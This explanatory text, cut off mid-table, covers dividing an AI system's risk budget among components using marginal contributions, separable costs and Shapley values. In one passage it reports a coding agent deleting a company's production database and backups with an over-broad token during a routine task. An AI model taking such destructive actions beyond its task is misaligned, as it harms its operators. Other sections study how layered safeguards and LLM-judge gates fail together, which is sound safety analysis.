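# Dividing a system-wide risk budget among interacting AI components: marginal contributions, Euler allocation and the Shapley value

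## What a risk budget is and why component risks do not add up

A risk budget is the highest total risk that an organisation will tolerate from a system. Total risk here means a single number that measures the harm from the whole system over a stated period or volume of use. It might be harmful incidents per million tasks for an AI agent, or a sum of money per year for a line of business. Outside assessors have begun to ask AI developers for such a figure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls on companies to state the maximum risk they will accept, ideally as a probability and a severity.

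A risk budget is hard for an organisation to divide because an AI system rarely has a single owner. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a customer-service chatbot whose model comes from one organisation and runs on another's servers, while a client's developers add safety guardrails and company knowledge. Each party sees and controls little beyond its own piece. Responsibility can also be split within a single company, where one team may train the model, another decide which tools it can use, and another run the filter on its output. If the company tolerates a certain number of incidents, someone has to divide that number among the teams.

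A component here is a separately owned part of an AI system whose failures can contribute to harm. The definition includes ownership because no technical criterion settles where one part ends and the next begins. Neumann and Singh point out that a content-moderation service looks like one component to an outside auditor and like several to the people who run it. For budgeting, the useful boundary is where responsibility passes from one owner to another.

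Other fields have long faced this problem. A bank estimates its economic capital, the buffer it needs against unexpected losses, for the bank as a whole and then splits it among business units. Tasche (2007), in *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios*, explains that the split is used to find concentrations of risk, price products and improve the portfolio. Insurers have to divide operating costs among their classes of business, which *An Application of Game Theory* ranks among the hardest tasks in accounting. Public agencies have to divide the cost of a dam or a water network among those who benefit. Young, Okada and Hashimoto (1980), in *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development*, note that the problem is trivial if the cost of serving a group equals the sum of the costs of serving each member alone. Allocation methods are needed because the two are almost never equal.

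Three families of methods came out of this work. A marginal contribution is the total risk with a component as it is, minus the total risk with a stand-in, such as a perfect version, in its place. Euler allocation multiplies a component's size by the rate at which total risk grows with that size. The Shapley value is the average risk a component adds across every possible order of adding the components. None of these methods has replaced the others, and *Sharpening Shapley Allocation* (2025) still compares Euler and Shapley allocations of bank capital with simple proportional ones.

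### Explaining, charging and setting limits

Each method assigns each component a share of the total risk. A method has the property of full allocation if its shares sum exactly to the total. An organisation may want shares for quite different purposes, and can easily switch from one purpose to another without noticing.

Dividing risk among components can serve three purposes. The first is to explain current risk, so that management knows where last quarter's incidents came from and where to look first. The second is to charge teams for risk, which means counting each team's share against it as a cost, a score or a deduction from what it may deploy. The third is to set limits on future risk. A limit is a requirement that a team can check on its own component, such as a maximum failure rate.

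A number that works well for one of these jobs can work badly for another. Suppose that the planning model in an agent gets worse while the output filter stays the same. More harmful outputs now reach the filter, so more get past it and cause harm, and an allocation method may well assign the filter a larger share of the risk. That share is reasonable as an explanation, but using it as a charge penalizes the filter team for something the planner team did. It is nearly useless as a limit, because the filter team cannot tell from its own component whether it is complying.

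The Basel Committee's *Range of practices and issues in economic capital frameworks* (2009) describes banks that use the same capital figures to find concentrations, price loans, judge the performance of units and plan within a risk appetite set by the board. It also reports that banks first developed economic capital to allocate capital and assess performance, which mostly required risks to be accurate only relative to one another. Later uses, such as deciding how much capital the whole bank needs, require the absolute level to be accurate as well. Similarly, a rough ranking of an AI system's components is enough to direct an investigation, but a limit meant to keep total risk under a fixed budget requires accurate absolute levels.

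Charging seems to provoke the strongest feelings. The Basel Committee cites anecdotal evidence that incentives are the most sensitive matter for most bank managers, and that they draw managers into the technical detail of allocation. Yet pay schemes ranked quite low among the uses of economic capital in business units. Firms usually pass limits down through a hierarchy. In a separate document, the Basel Committee describes firms with nested systems of limits and committees that decide how to set and allocate them.

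### Two deployments: the whole is smaller than the sum

Two invented examples run through everything that follows. The simpler one, the deployment example, resembles a bank's portfolio.

A company runs an AI model in two deployments, A and B, each with its own team; each deployment counts as a component. Mistakes cost the company money in both, and the cost varies from year to year. The company measures risk by the standard deviation of the yearly loss, which is roughly how far a typical year's loss lies from the average. The standard deviation is 3 for deployment A and 4 for deployment B, in millions of dollars. The example rests on three assumptions:

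- The company's loss is the sum of the losses in the two deployments.
- The two losses are independent, so a bad year in A makes a bad year in B neither more nor less likely.
- Each loss scales with the size of its deployment, so that doubling A would turn its 3 into 6. (This is realistic when a flaw hits all users of a deployment at once.)

For independent losses the variances add, and a variance is the square of a standard deviation. The total risk is therefore

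$$\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = \sqrt{25} = 5.$$

A component's standalone risk is the total risk when only that component contributes. Here the standalone risks are 3 and 4, which sum to 7, but the total risk is 5. This reduction is called diversification. It happens because a very bad year for A is usually an ordinary or good year for B, so the extremes partly cancel.

The size of the gap depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the two losses. The total risk is $\sqrt{25 + 24\rho}$, which is about 6.1 when $\rho = 0.5$ and 7 when $\rho = 1$. Tasche measures diversification with an index, the total risk divided by the sum of the standalone risks. The index is 5/7, or about 0.71, when the losses are uncorrelated, and a value of 1 would mean no diversification.

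The gap also depends on the choice of risk measure. If the company had measured risk by the average yearly loss, the two figures would add up whatever the correlation, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. In the deployment example, every dollar of loss belongs to either team A or team B, but the variability of the total is less than the sum of the teams' variabilities. The teams therefore have to divide a saving of 2, which neither could have had without the other.

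### Three components of an agent: the whole is larger than the sum

In many AI failures, several components together produce a single loss. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the entire production database of PocketOS, a firm that makes software for car rental companies, along with its backups. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, and Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that it used a root token, a credential with very broad powers. The founder blamed both the agent and the cloud provider, whose interface wiped the backups together with the database, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*. A narrower token would have stopped the command, and backups the agent couldn't reach would have made the deletion a minor problem.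 No sensible accounting can divide that loss among the agent, the token and the backup system in the way that the company above can divide its losses between A and B.

This is conjunctive harm: harm that occurs only if two or more components fail together. The agent example puts numbers on it. An agent has three components, each with its own team:

- a planner model P, which decides what to do and writes the agent's messages and commands;
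- a tool-permission layer T, which allows or refuses each use of a tool;
- an output filter F, which screens messages and commands before they take effect.

For each component, $x$ is its failure rate relative to today. A value of 1 is today's rate, 0.5 is half as many failures, and 0 is perfection. The total risk, in harmful incidents per million tasks, is

$$R = 10\,x_P + 20\,x_P x_F + 30\,x_P x_T x_F.$$

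With every $x$ equal to 1 this comes to 60.

| Term | Incidents today | What has to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| $10\,x_P$ | 10 | The planner makes a harmful choice of a kind that neither safeguard covers, such as cancelling the wrong customer's order through a tool it may properly use. |
| $20\,x_P x_F$ | 20 | The planner writes a harmful message and the filter misses it. No tool is involved, so the permission layer has no part in it. |
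| $30\,x_P x_T x_F$ | 30 | The planner issues a destructive command, the permission layer allows it, and the filter lets it through. |

Measuring what one component does alone requires specifying what happens to the others. A component's reference state is what replaces it in computing a contribution. For now, this is a perfect version, with $x = 0$. The coalition risk of a set of components is the total risk when those components are in their real state and all others are in their reference state. For instance, the coalition risk of P and F is 30, because a perfect permission layer removes the last term of the formula and leaves 10 + 20. A standalone risk is the coalition risk of a single component.

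The planner's standalone risk is 10. The permission layer and the filter each have a standalone risk of 0, because with a perfect planner nothing harmful reaches them and their defects do no damage. The standalone risks therefore sum to 10, but the total risk is 60, so 50 of the 60 cannot be attributed to any component alone. The ratio of total risk to summed standalone risk, which was 0.71 for the two deployments, is 6 here.

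This gap arises because most of the 60 incidents involve two or three components, so they cannot be divided by component, although they divide exactly by type into 10, 20 and 30. The choice of risk measure is not the cause, since $R$ is an average count, and average counts added up in the deployment example. The two examples also respond differently to improvement. Halving the size of both deployments halves the total, from 5 to 2.5, while halving all three failure rates in the agent reduces the total from 60 to 5 + 5 + 3.75 = 13.75, a fall of more than three quarters.

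Adding up standalone risks can overstate or understate the total, so it is not a reliably cautious method. It gives 7 instead of 5 for the deployments, and 10 instead of 60 for the agent. The Basel Committee warns that banks typically estimate each kind of risk with little regard to how it interacts with the others, so a plain sum may be too low even though it allows for no diversification. Tests of AI components in isolation have the same weakness. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, note that good behaviour in the parts does not always produce good behaviour in the whole, and conclude that people have to assess system effects at the level of the system. Writing the budget as a sum does not remove the problem. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, write theirs as a sum over datasets, hardware and models, and acknowledge that their calibration procedure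 absorbs the interactions into the component figures.

### The independence assumption

The products in the formula are right if the components fail independently. For the last term, suppose the planner issues a destructive command in 3,000 of every million tasks, the permission layer wrongly allows 10% of such commands, and the filter misses 10%. If the two safeguards err independently, 300 commands pass the permission layer and 30 of those also pass the filter. If the filter misses exactly the commands that the permission layer wrongly allows, all 300 get through. In a more extreme example from *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025), ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time all fail together once in ten billion cases if they are independent, and 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated.

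In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured whether gates that screen an agent's proposed actions fail independently. The test set held 560 actions that a gate should block. A layer of fixed rules missed 13.4% of them, and a language model acting as judge missed 10.5%. If the two failed independently, about 1.4% of the actions would get past both, and 1.3% did. For two language-model judges that each missed 10.5%, the expected share was 1.1%, but 5.2% of the actions got past both, nearly five times as many.

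So the agent example is most believable if its permission layer uses fixed rules and its filter is a language model. If both were language models, the formula would probably underestimate the risk. Even the favourable result is limited, because no attacker in Yang's test adapted to the gates, and someone who knew the rules could write a command that none of them matched.

Dependence between failures matters mainly when something changes. An organisation that counts its incidents knows that there are 60 today, however the failures are related, but it needs the formula to predict how many an improvement will prevent. In Yang's data, adding a set of cloud-specific rules cut the rule layer's own miss rate by 20% (on the stricter count, where passing an action to a human counts as a miss), yet the enlarged layer caught no more of the actions that stacks of three judges had let through than the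 original layer did. In the agent example, a 20% improvement in the permission layer removes 6 of the 30 incidents in the last term, but in a system like the one Yang measured, it might remove none.

Assuming that the components fail independently does not settle how to divide the risk among them. Each of the 50 shared incidents required both the planner and the filter to fail, and 30 of them also required the permission layer to fail. The planner team can argue that the safeguards exist because planners make mistakes. The filter team can answer that a better planner would leave the filter nothing to catch, and the permission team can point out that 20 of the 50 incidents did not involve its layer. The budget has to cover all 60 incidents, so the 50 shared ones must be assigned somehow, but these arguments, though all true, do not determine each team's share.

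## Defining the total risk and each component's reference state

Before any method can settle the argument between the planner, filter and permission teams, the organisation has to choose a measure of harm, a list of components, a reference state for each component, and a model of how the components' failures depend on one another. These choices can substantially change a team's share of the risk, and the choice of reference state can even determine whether that share is positive or negative.

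### Choosing the measure

The agent example measures risk as expected harm, the average harm over a stated period or volume of use. An organisation could instead use the probability that harm exceeds a threshold, or expected shortfall, which is the average harm in a stated worst fraction of cases, such as the worst 1% of years.

The deployment example shows how differently the three behave. Suppose yearly losses are normally distributed, with means of $10 million in deployment A and $15 million in deployment B, and the same standard deviations as before, $3 million and $4 million. The company cannot afford to lose more than $35 million in a year.

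| Measure | A alone | B alone | Sum | Whole company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average yearly loss | 10 | 15 | 25 | 25 |
| Chance of losing more than 35 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 2.3% |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1% of years | 18.0 | 25.7 | 43.7 | 38.3 |

The two deployments' average losses add up exactly to the company's average loss. Neither deployment could realistically lose 35 on its own, but the company will lose that much about one year in 44, so the threshold probabilities don't add. Diversification makes the company's expected shortfall smaller than the sum of the standalone figures. Whenever losses simply add, expected shortfall can never exceed that sum, but the probability of crossing a threshold can exceed the sum of the standalone probabilities.

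Expected harm is the easiest of the three to estimate and explain, but it treats a thousand losses of $1,000 the same as one loss of $1 million. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, considers it insufficient for a decision maker who cares more about extremes than averages, and prefers to describe risk by the chances that losses exceed various levels. A threshold probability suits an organisation that knows how large a loss it could not survive. But losses of 36 and 360 count the same if both exceed the threshold, so a team gains nothing by making a failure less severe unless it can bring the loss below that level. Expected shortfall takes size into account, but estimating it depends on the rarest cases, which have the least data. Expected harm is probably enough for a company whose worst plausible incident is a mistaken refund, but a company whose agent could delete a production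 database should also set a budget for a tail measure.

If the company ran the agent in two separate deployments, with a million tasks in each, it could expect 60 + 60 = 120 incidents. Within a single agent, even expected harm does not add up across components. Halving the planner's failure rate prevents 30 incidents if the filter stays as it is today, but only 5 if the filter is perfect. The number of incidents attributable to the planner therefore depends on the state of the filter.

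The measure also needs a fixed period and a unit that someone can check. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) computes a risk score of 2,563,283 for a simulated warehouse robot over 0.75 seconds. According to the paper, its scores are good only for comparison and do not estimate absolute losses. Such a score can help an engineer choose between two designs, but a board could not sensibly decide how many points to tolerate.

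### Deciding what counts as a component

The total risk should reflect everything that affects the harm, including things that nobody in the organisation is responsible for. Paté-Cornell's failure scenarios include human actions and external events as well as technical faults. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) go further in *Unsafe at any AUC* and treat review processes, procurement and staff incentives as parts of an AI system.

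An organisation need not assign a share of the risk to everything that affects the total. The calculation has to include the behaviour of users and attackers, because both affect the total. But an organisation cannot charge an attacker or hold one to a limit, so assigning an attacker a share would serve no purpose. Assigning shares to fewer components also saves work, because each added component doubles the number of coalitions whose risk the organisation may have to estimate.

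Human reviewers belong on the list if they have a manager and a measurable miss rate. Suppose reviewers now stop half of the 60 destructive commands that would otherwise cause harm. Cutting the review team would add 30 incidents, raising the system's total from 60 to 90. If reviewers were not on the list, those 30 incidents would be attributed to the planner, the permission layer and the filter, even though none of them had changed.

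In Yang's study of gates for agent actions, one language-model judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human. That judge missed 1.4% of the actions if a referral counts as a catch, and 9.8% if it counts as a miss. Switching between the two rules reversed five conclusions, and each time, counting referrals as catches favoured the judge that referred most often. Yang had no data on what human reviewers would have done with those cases, so the right rule depends on whether a deployment has reviewers and how good they are.

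One measure of total risk is the probability that an input drawn at random from expected use leads the agent to do something dangerous. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, point out that this measure is useless against an attacker, who will look for the inputs that ordinary users never produce. They also consider measuring how hard a dangerous input is to construct, but the number of candidates to check grows exponentially with the assurance required. A workable compromise is to report two totals, one for ordinary use and one for a specified attack, such as a week's work by a skilled testing team.

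Kroll and colleagues raise the harder problem that accidents can happen even when every component works as specified. The formula in the agent example can't account for these accidents, because it gives a total of 0 when every $x$ is 0. A real system would probably need a constant term for them, most naturally assigned to whoever decides how the components fit together. Kroll and colleagues also criticise analysts who multiply small failure probabilities, sometimes taken on trust from a component's manufacturer, and then dismiss the product as negligible. The agent formula also multiplies failure rates, and the most serious part of this criticism doesn't apply to it only because its coefficients come from a count of actual incidents.

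### Choosing the reference state

A component's marginal contribution depends on what takes its place in the comparison. Today's filter misses one harmful output in ten. With no filter at all, every harmful output would get past that point, ten times as many as now, so $x_F$ would be 10 and the total would be

$$10 + 20 \times 10 + 30 \times 10 = 510.$$

The table compares today's total of 60 with four possible replacements. The two approved versions are invented.

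| What replaces today's filter | $x_F$ | Total with the replacement | Filter's marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect filter | 0 | 10 | 60 − 10 = +50 |
| No filter | 10 | 510 | 60 − 510 = −450 |
| An approved version that missed 12% | 1.2 | 70 | 60 − 70 = −10 |
| An approved version that missed 8% | 0.8 | 50 | 60 − 50 = +10 |

Every row describes the same filter on the same day. The filter is a source of 50 incidents in one row and is credited with preventing 450 in the next. Both numbers are correct. Fifty incidents happen because the filter is imperfect, and 450 more would happen without it.

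Nuclear engineers faced this problem decades ago and kept both numbers. *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983) defined two measures for a safety feature. Risk reduction worth helps decide which improvements could lower risk most, and risk achievement worth helps decide which features most need upkeep. *Importance Measures from Complex Reliability Simulations* (Borgonovo and Smith, 2025) gives risk reduction worth as today's risk minus the risk with the component perfectly reliable, and risk achievement worth as the risk with the component failed minus today's risk. If a failed filter lets everything through, the filter in the agent example has a risk reduction worth of 60 − 10 = 50 and a risk achievement worth of 510 − 60 = 450. Engineers also write both as ratios, here 60/10 = 6 and 510/60 = 8.5.

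The two measures can rank components differently. Borgonovo and Smith analyse a system with two parallel lines, each with a pump and a valve. A pump has a 6.9% chance of failing over a day, and a valve has a 4.7% chance. All four parts have the same risk achievement worth, a ratio of 8.84, because the measure assumes that the part has failed, regardless of how often that happens. By their figures, making a pump perfect would remove about 50% more risk than making a valve perfect. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance, *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, cautions that importance measures give different insights depending on how they are defined.

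A perfect reference state does not depend on the component's history or on what the company would do without it. It also suits a budget, because the agent has no incidents when all three components are perfect and the whole 60 can therefore be divided among them. The drawback is that nobody can build a perfect filter, and a team with the best filter on the market may resent a figure of +50.

If the reference state is the component's absence, safeguard teams get credit for the harm they prevent, which matters when someone proposes to cut their funding. But this requires a guess about a system that nobody would run, because without a filter the company would restrict the agent's tools or withdraw it rather than accept 510 incidents. The comparison also works badly for the planner. Without a planner, the agent does nothing and causes no incidents, so the planner's contribution is +60, the same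 as against a perfect planner.

The last approved version is the most practical reference state for reviewing a change. The company has run it and knows its risk at least roughly, so a team can be fairly sure what a contribution of +10 means. Karim and colleagues use a similar comparison when they define the effectiveness of a set of controls as the probability of catastrophe under a baseline policy divided by the probability under the controls. For their warehouse robot, the controls cut the probability from about 77% to 51%, a ratio of 1.527. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a similar provision. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers may not have to publish certain safety summaries for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer".

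Using a component's previously approved version as its reference state has two dangers. First, approval in one setting may mean little in another. Kroll and colleagues recall that Boeing cited a subsystem's record in a military tanker as evidence that it was safe in the 737 MAX, where it differed in important ways that pilots did not know about, and fatal crashes followed. Second, safety can decline gradually. If five successive filter releases each let through 10% more than the one before, and all are approved, the total rises from 60 to about 90. Yet no release has a measured contribution above about 7, because each is compared only with its predecessor.

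If every component's reference state is its last approved version, the methods divide only the change in risk since approval, and most of the 60 incidents are not assigned to any component. Perfection is usually the better reference state for dividing a whole budget, and the calculations below use it unless otherwise noted. The choice of reference state also changes Shapley shares.

### Shared causes of failure

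The agent formula multiplies failure rates, which is correct only if the components fail independently, and a shared cause of failure would violate that condition. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same condition for the usual argument for layered protection, that an attacker's chance of success is the product of the layers' miss rates.

Suppose the company adds a second filter to the agent, and it also misses 10% of harmful outputs. If the two filters fail independently, 1% of harmful outputs get past both. That is a tenth of today's rate, so $x_F$ falls to 0.1 and the total falls from 60 to 15.

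Now suppose that both filters use the same base model, and that 5% of harmful outputs are of a kind this model does not recognise. Both filters miss all of those. On the remaining 95%, each misses 5.26%, independently of the other, which keeps each filter's overall miss rate at 10%. The probability that both miss is

$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.0526^2 \approx 0.0526.$$

This is more than five times the 1% that the product formula gives. The total falls only to about 36, so the second filter prevents 24 incidents instead of 45. If both teams eliminated every miss outside the blind spot, the total would fall by only about one more incident.

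Reliability engineers describe such cases with the beta factor, the probability that the cause of one failure also disables the other channels. Here it is 0.5, since half of each filter's misses come from the blind spot. The calculation can account for this by using conditional probabilities, as Paté-Cornell recommends. The chance that both filters miss is the chance that the first misses, multiplied by the chance that the second misses *given that the first has*. The second filter misses 10% of all harmful outputs but about 53% of those that got past the first, and the company needs to measure the second figure.

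*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an old experiment in which Knight and Leveson found that programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. The paper also cites more recent work by Nogueira and colleagues on code from twelve AI models, in which combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

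Why failures coincide is less clear, and it matters for allocation. If the base model is the cause, its owner belongs on the list of components, and moving one filter to another model should help. If some cases are hard for every component, a different model may change little. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) examined safeguards that all wrapped one model and found that 71% of the association between failures reflected how hard each harmful behaviour was to elicit from the undefended model. The researchers had expected the shared model to be the explanation, but they did not vary it while holding the safeguards fixed, so they could neither confirm nor rule out a shared cause. Yang's estimates of the share due to difficulty ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on how he measured it. He also found that judges from different vendors missed the same actions about as often as judges from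 one vendor did.

Even fixed rules and a language model are not always independent. Yang's favourable result for that pairing came from his own project's test sets. On an outside collection of risky code, where every layer missed most cases, the pairing was only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. Independence therefore has to be measured on the kind of cases the system will face.

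### Components that are safe alone and unsafe together

So far every component has had some failure rate of its own. In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) proves a result about components that pass every individual test. He describes a system by its capabilities and the rules for combining them. A rule might be that anyone who can read customer records and send external email can leak the records. A set of capabilities is safe if no chain of rules leads from it to a forbidden capability.

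The proof needs only three capabilities, $u_1$, $u_2$ and $f$, where $f$ is forbidden, and one rule, that $u_1$ and $u_2$ together give $f$. A component with only $u_1$ or only $u_2$ is safe because the rule requires both. A system that combines the two components can reach $f$. Each component's standalone risk is therefore zero, but the total risk is not. Spera also shows that this cannot happen if each rule has only one precondition.

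The theorem proves that individual safety does not guarantee joint safety. It does not prove that any particular system is unsafe, and it yields no incident rate, because a capability in this model is either reachable or not. Spera leaves a probabilistic version open. He acknowledges that the underlying mathematics is not new and that security researchers have long known that harmless permissions can combine into a dangerous one. In 900 records of AI agents using several tools, he found that 42.6% contained a step with joint preconditions. This suggests that joint preconditions are common in ordinary work, but none of the records documents an accident.

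The theorem also does not rule out checking the whole system. Given a complete list of rules, a computer can quickly find everything that a combination of components can reach. But it is hard to know all the rules, and an organisation will not have listed a dangerous combination it has not thought of.

The company could also test individual components more strictly. Banning $u_1$ everywhere would prevent $f$, but it would also forbid every harmless use of $u_1$. Franco and Gershenson prove that some such loss is unavoidable. In their example, each sender transmits one number, and each receiver runs a dangerous program if it receives its own number. Sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 is safe with receiver 1, so a list of approved agents that allows every safe pair has to include all four. But that list also allows sender 1 with receiver 1, which is dangerous, so no list can allow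 exactly the safe pairs.

A risk budget therefore requires a search for possible harms across the assembled system. If each team lists only the harms its own component could cause, no team lists a harm like $f$, so the total risk omits it and no allocation method can divide it among the components.

### Signs of a badly defined problem

Some warning signs appear before anyone has computed a share:

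- Analysts with the same data disagree about whether a safeguard adds risk or removes it. They are probably using different reference states.
- The total changes when two teams merge. Putting the filter and the permission layer under one manager prevents no incidents, so a total that moves is an artefact of adding up team figures.
- No count of real events could show the total to be wrong.
- The incident log contains cases in which every listed component did its job. Either the list is too short or the formula needs a constant term with an owner.
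- The ranking of components reverses under another reasonable way of counting, as it did with Yang's referrals to humans.

An outage can also test the formula. If the filter goes down for an hour while the agent keeps working, the formula predicts 8.5 times the usual rate of incidents. If the rate only triples, then the filter had been missing many of the same commands as the permission layer, or something not on the list, perhaps an attentive operator, was also stopping harm.

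## Charging each component for the risk it adds

The simplest way to give a component a share of the risk is to charge it its marginal contribution. Let $R(N)$ be the total risk with every component in its real state, and $R(N \setminus i)$ the coalition risk of all the components except $i$. The marginal contribution of component $i$ is then

$$m_i = R(N) - R(N \setminus i).$$

Finance and cost accounting both use this formula, under different names. *Suitability of Capital Allocations for Performance Measurement* (Kromer and Overbeck, 2013) calls it the with-without allocation and traces it in part to *Theory of Risk Capital in Financial Firms* (Merton and Perold, 1993). Merton and Perold define a firm's risk capital as the cost of complete insurance against a loss on its net assets, as *Theory of Capital Allocation* (Erel, Myers and Read, 2013) explains. A business's contribution is the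 part of that cost the firm would save by giving the business up. Cost accountants call the difference the separable cost, which *Game Theory and Cost Allocation Problems* (Tijs and Driessen, 1986) defines as the rise in cost when one participant joins a project that already serves all the others.

Here, a component's marginal contribution is the effect of adding or removing the whole component. Several finance authors call the effect of adding or dropping a whole business "incremental", and use "marginal" for the effect of a small change in the business's size.

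In the deployment example, the reference state is a closed deployment, which loses nothing. In the agent example it is a perfect component.

| Component | Total today | Total with the reference state | Marginal contribution | Standalone risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment A | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Deployment B | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Planner | 60 | 0 | 60 | 10 |
| Permission layer | 60 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
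| Output filter | 60 | 10 | 50 | 0 |

The deployments' contributions sum to 3, but the total is 5, so 2 would be unassigned. The agent's contributions sum to 140, although only 60 incidents occurred.

### Why the contributions miss the total

The formula treats each component as the last one added. When deployment A joins a company that already runs B, total risk rises by 1 instead of 3, so A gets credit for the whole diversification saving of 2. B gets credit for the same saving, so their contributions sum to 7 − 2 − 2 = 3.

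The contributions still add up to less than the total risk when there are many deployments. Suppose a company runs 100 independent deployments, each with a standard deviation of 1. Their combined standard deviation is 10, and closing any one of them lowers it to about 9.95. Each contribution is therefore about 0.05, and all 100 sum to about 5, half the total. The contributions sum to the full total only if the losses are perfectly correlated, because diversification then produces no reduction in risk to count twice.

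In the agent, the double counting runs the other way. An incident that required three failures would not have happened if any of the three components had been perfect, so it appears in full in three contributions:

$$10 \times 1 + 20 \times 2 + 30 \times 3 = 140.$$

Dividing 140 by 60 gives about 2.3, which is the average number of components that had to fail for an incident to happen.

A group's contribution can also differ from the sum of its members' contributions. The filter and the permission layer have separate contributions that sum to 80 incidents, but making both perfect would prevent only 50, because every command that the permission layer wrongly allowed also had to get past the filter. If one manager took over both and they were counted as one component, the sum of all contributions would fall from 140 to 110.

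In a real system, harms may partly cancel across deployments while failures compound within each one. The resulting errors could offset each other, so contributions that sum to the total do not prove that the components are independent.

### Scaling the contributions to fit

An obvious fix is to multiply each contribution by the total divided by the sum of the contributions. For the deployments this factor is 5/3, so A gets about 1.7 and B about 3.3. For the agent it is 60/140, so the planner gets 25.7, the permission layer 12.9 and the filter 21.4.

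These shares sum to the total, but they no longer measure how much the total would fall if a deployment were closed. Closing deployment A would reduce the total by 1, although its share is 1.7. Tasche adds that rescaled contributions can be a poor guide to growth, because a business may earn more on its share of capital than the bank earns overall, yet expanding it may lower the bank's return.

Rescaling also spreads the effects of one component's failures over the others. Ten of the agent's incidents involve only the planner. If the planner team eliminated them, the total would fall to 50 and the contributions would be 50, 30 and 50. After rescaling, the planner's share would fall by about 6.5, and the permission layer's and filter's shares would fall by about 3.5 combined. Those two components had no part in the ten incidents, so their shares had included risk that only the planner created.

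Rescaling works worst when the contributions nearly cancel. Suppose the two deployments had a correlation of −0.5, so that a bad year for A tended to be a good year for B. The total risk would be 3.61, and the contributions would be −0.39 for A and 0.61 for B. These sum to only 0.21, so the scaling factor is about 17. B's share becomes 10.3, more than twice its standalone risk of 4, and A's becomes −6.7. A's negative contribution makes sense because A acts as a hedge, but the rescaled figures are unreasonable.

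### Separable costs first, then the remainder

Dam builders found a less crude fix. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a US public agency created in 1933, built dams for navigation, flood control and power, and its founding act required it to divide the costs among those purposes. *Cost Allocation* (Young, 1985) reports that separate projects would have cost $163.5 million, $140.8 million and $250.1 million respectively, or $554.4 million in all, while a combined system cost $412.6 million. The separable costs, meaning what each purpose added to the cost of the combined system, were only $45.2 million, $33.8 million and $111.0 million. Charging each purpose its separable cost would have left more than half the bill unpaid.

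The Authority said it had divided the costs by judgment, but J. S. Ransmeier, who studied the case in 1942, found that it had used a formula and rounded the results. The formula was a variant of one that the economist Martin Glaeser had proposed. Engineers later refined it into the separable-costs-remaining-benefits (SCRB) method, which became the main textbook method for reservoirs with several purposes.

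SCRB has three steps:

1. Charge each participant its separable cost, $s_i$.
2. Find its remaining benefit, $r_i$. This is the most it would be willing to pay, minus $s_i$. No participant would pay more than the project is worth to it, or more than its own separate project would cost, so its willingness to pay is the lower of those two amounts.
3. Divide the rest of the total cost $C$ in proportion to the remaining benefits.

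Participant $i$ therefore pays

$$y_i = s_i + \frac{r_i}{\sum_j r_j}\Big(C - \sum_j s_j\Big).$$

Young and colleagues consider a hypothetical case in which three towns can build a joint water supply for $10.6 million a year. Each town values the water at more than it would cost to supply itself alone, so the most it would pay toward the joint supply is that standalone cost.

| | Town A | Town B | Town C | Sum |
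|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone cost | 6.5 | 4.2 | 1.5 | 12.2 |
| Separable cost | 5.3 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 8.2 |
| Remaining benefit | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| SCRB charge | 6.02 | 3.56 | 1.02 | 10.6 |

After each town pays its separable cost, $2.4 million is left to divide. This is 60% of the towns' total remaining benefits, so each town also pays 60% of its own remaining benefit. All three pay less than they would alone. Dividing the total cost by population would have charged town A $7.07 million for water it could supply itself for $6.5 million.

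In the deployment example, the remaining benefits are 3 − 1 = 2 for A and 4 − 2 = 2 for B, and the contributions leave 2 to divide. Because the remaining benefits are equal, 1 is added to each contribution, so the shares are 1 + 1 = 2 for A and 2 + 1 = 3 for B.

In the agent, the contributions exceed the total by 80, so the method divides a reduction among the components instead of an addition. Each component's standalone risk is below its contribution, by 50 for the planner, 30 for the permission layer and 50 for the filter. Dividing the reduction of 80 in those proportions leaves the planner with 29.2, the permission layer with 11.5 and the filter with 19.2. If the team eliminates the planner's ten solo incidents, its share falls by exactly 10 and the other shares stay the same, which is an improvement on rescaling.

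The formula gives sensible results for the agent because all three remaining benefits have the same sign. In a system where some components diversify risk and others compound it, the remaining benefits can be positive for one team and negative for another. Their sum can then be close to zero, which can make the shares as extreme as the rescaled ones above.

### The Swedish water study

Young and colleagues also tested SCRB on real engineering data from the Skåne region of southern Sweden. They combined the region's 18 municipalities into six groups, because treating them separately would have meant estimating costs for 262,143 possible coalitions. A joint system for all six groups would cost 83.82 million kronor. The table gives each group's charge under several methods, in millions of kronor, and names each group after its main town.

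| Group | Standalone cost | Separable cost | By population | By water demand | SCRB | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ängelholm | 21.95 | 17.36 | 10.13 | 13.07 | 19.54 | 20.01 |
| Helsingborg | 17.08 | 9.85 | 21.00 | 16.01 | 13.28 | 10.71 |
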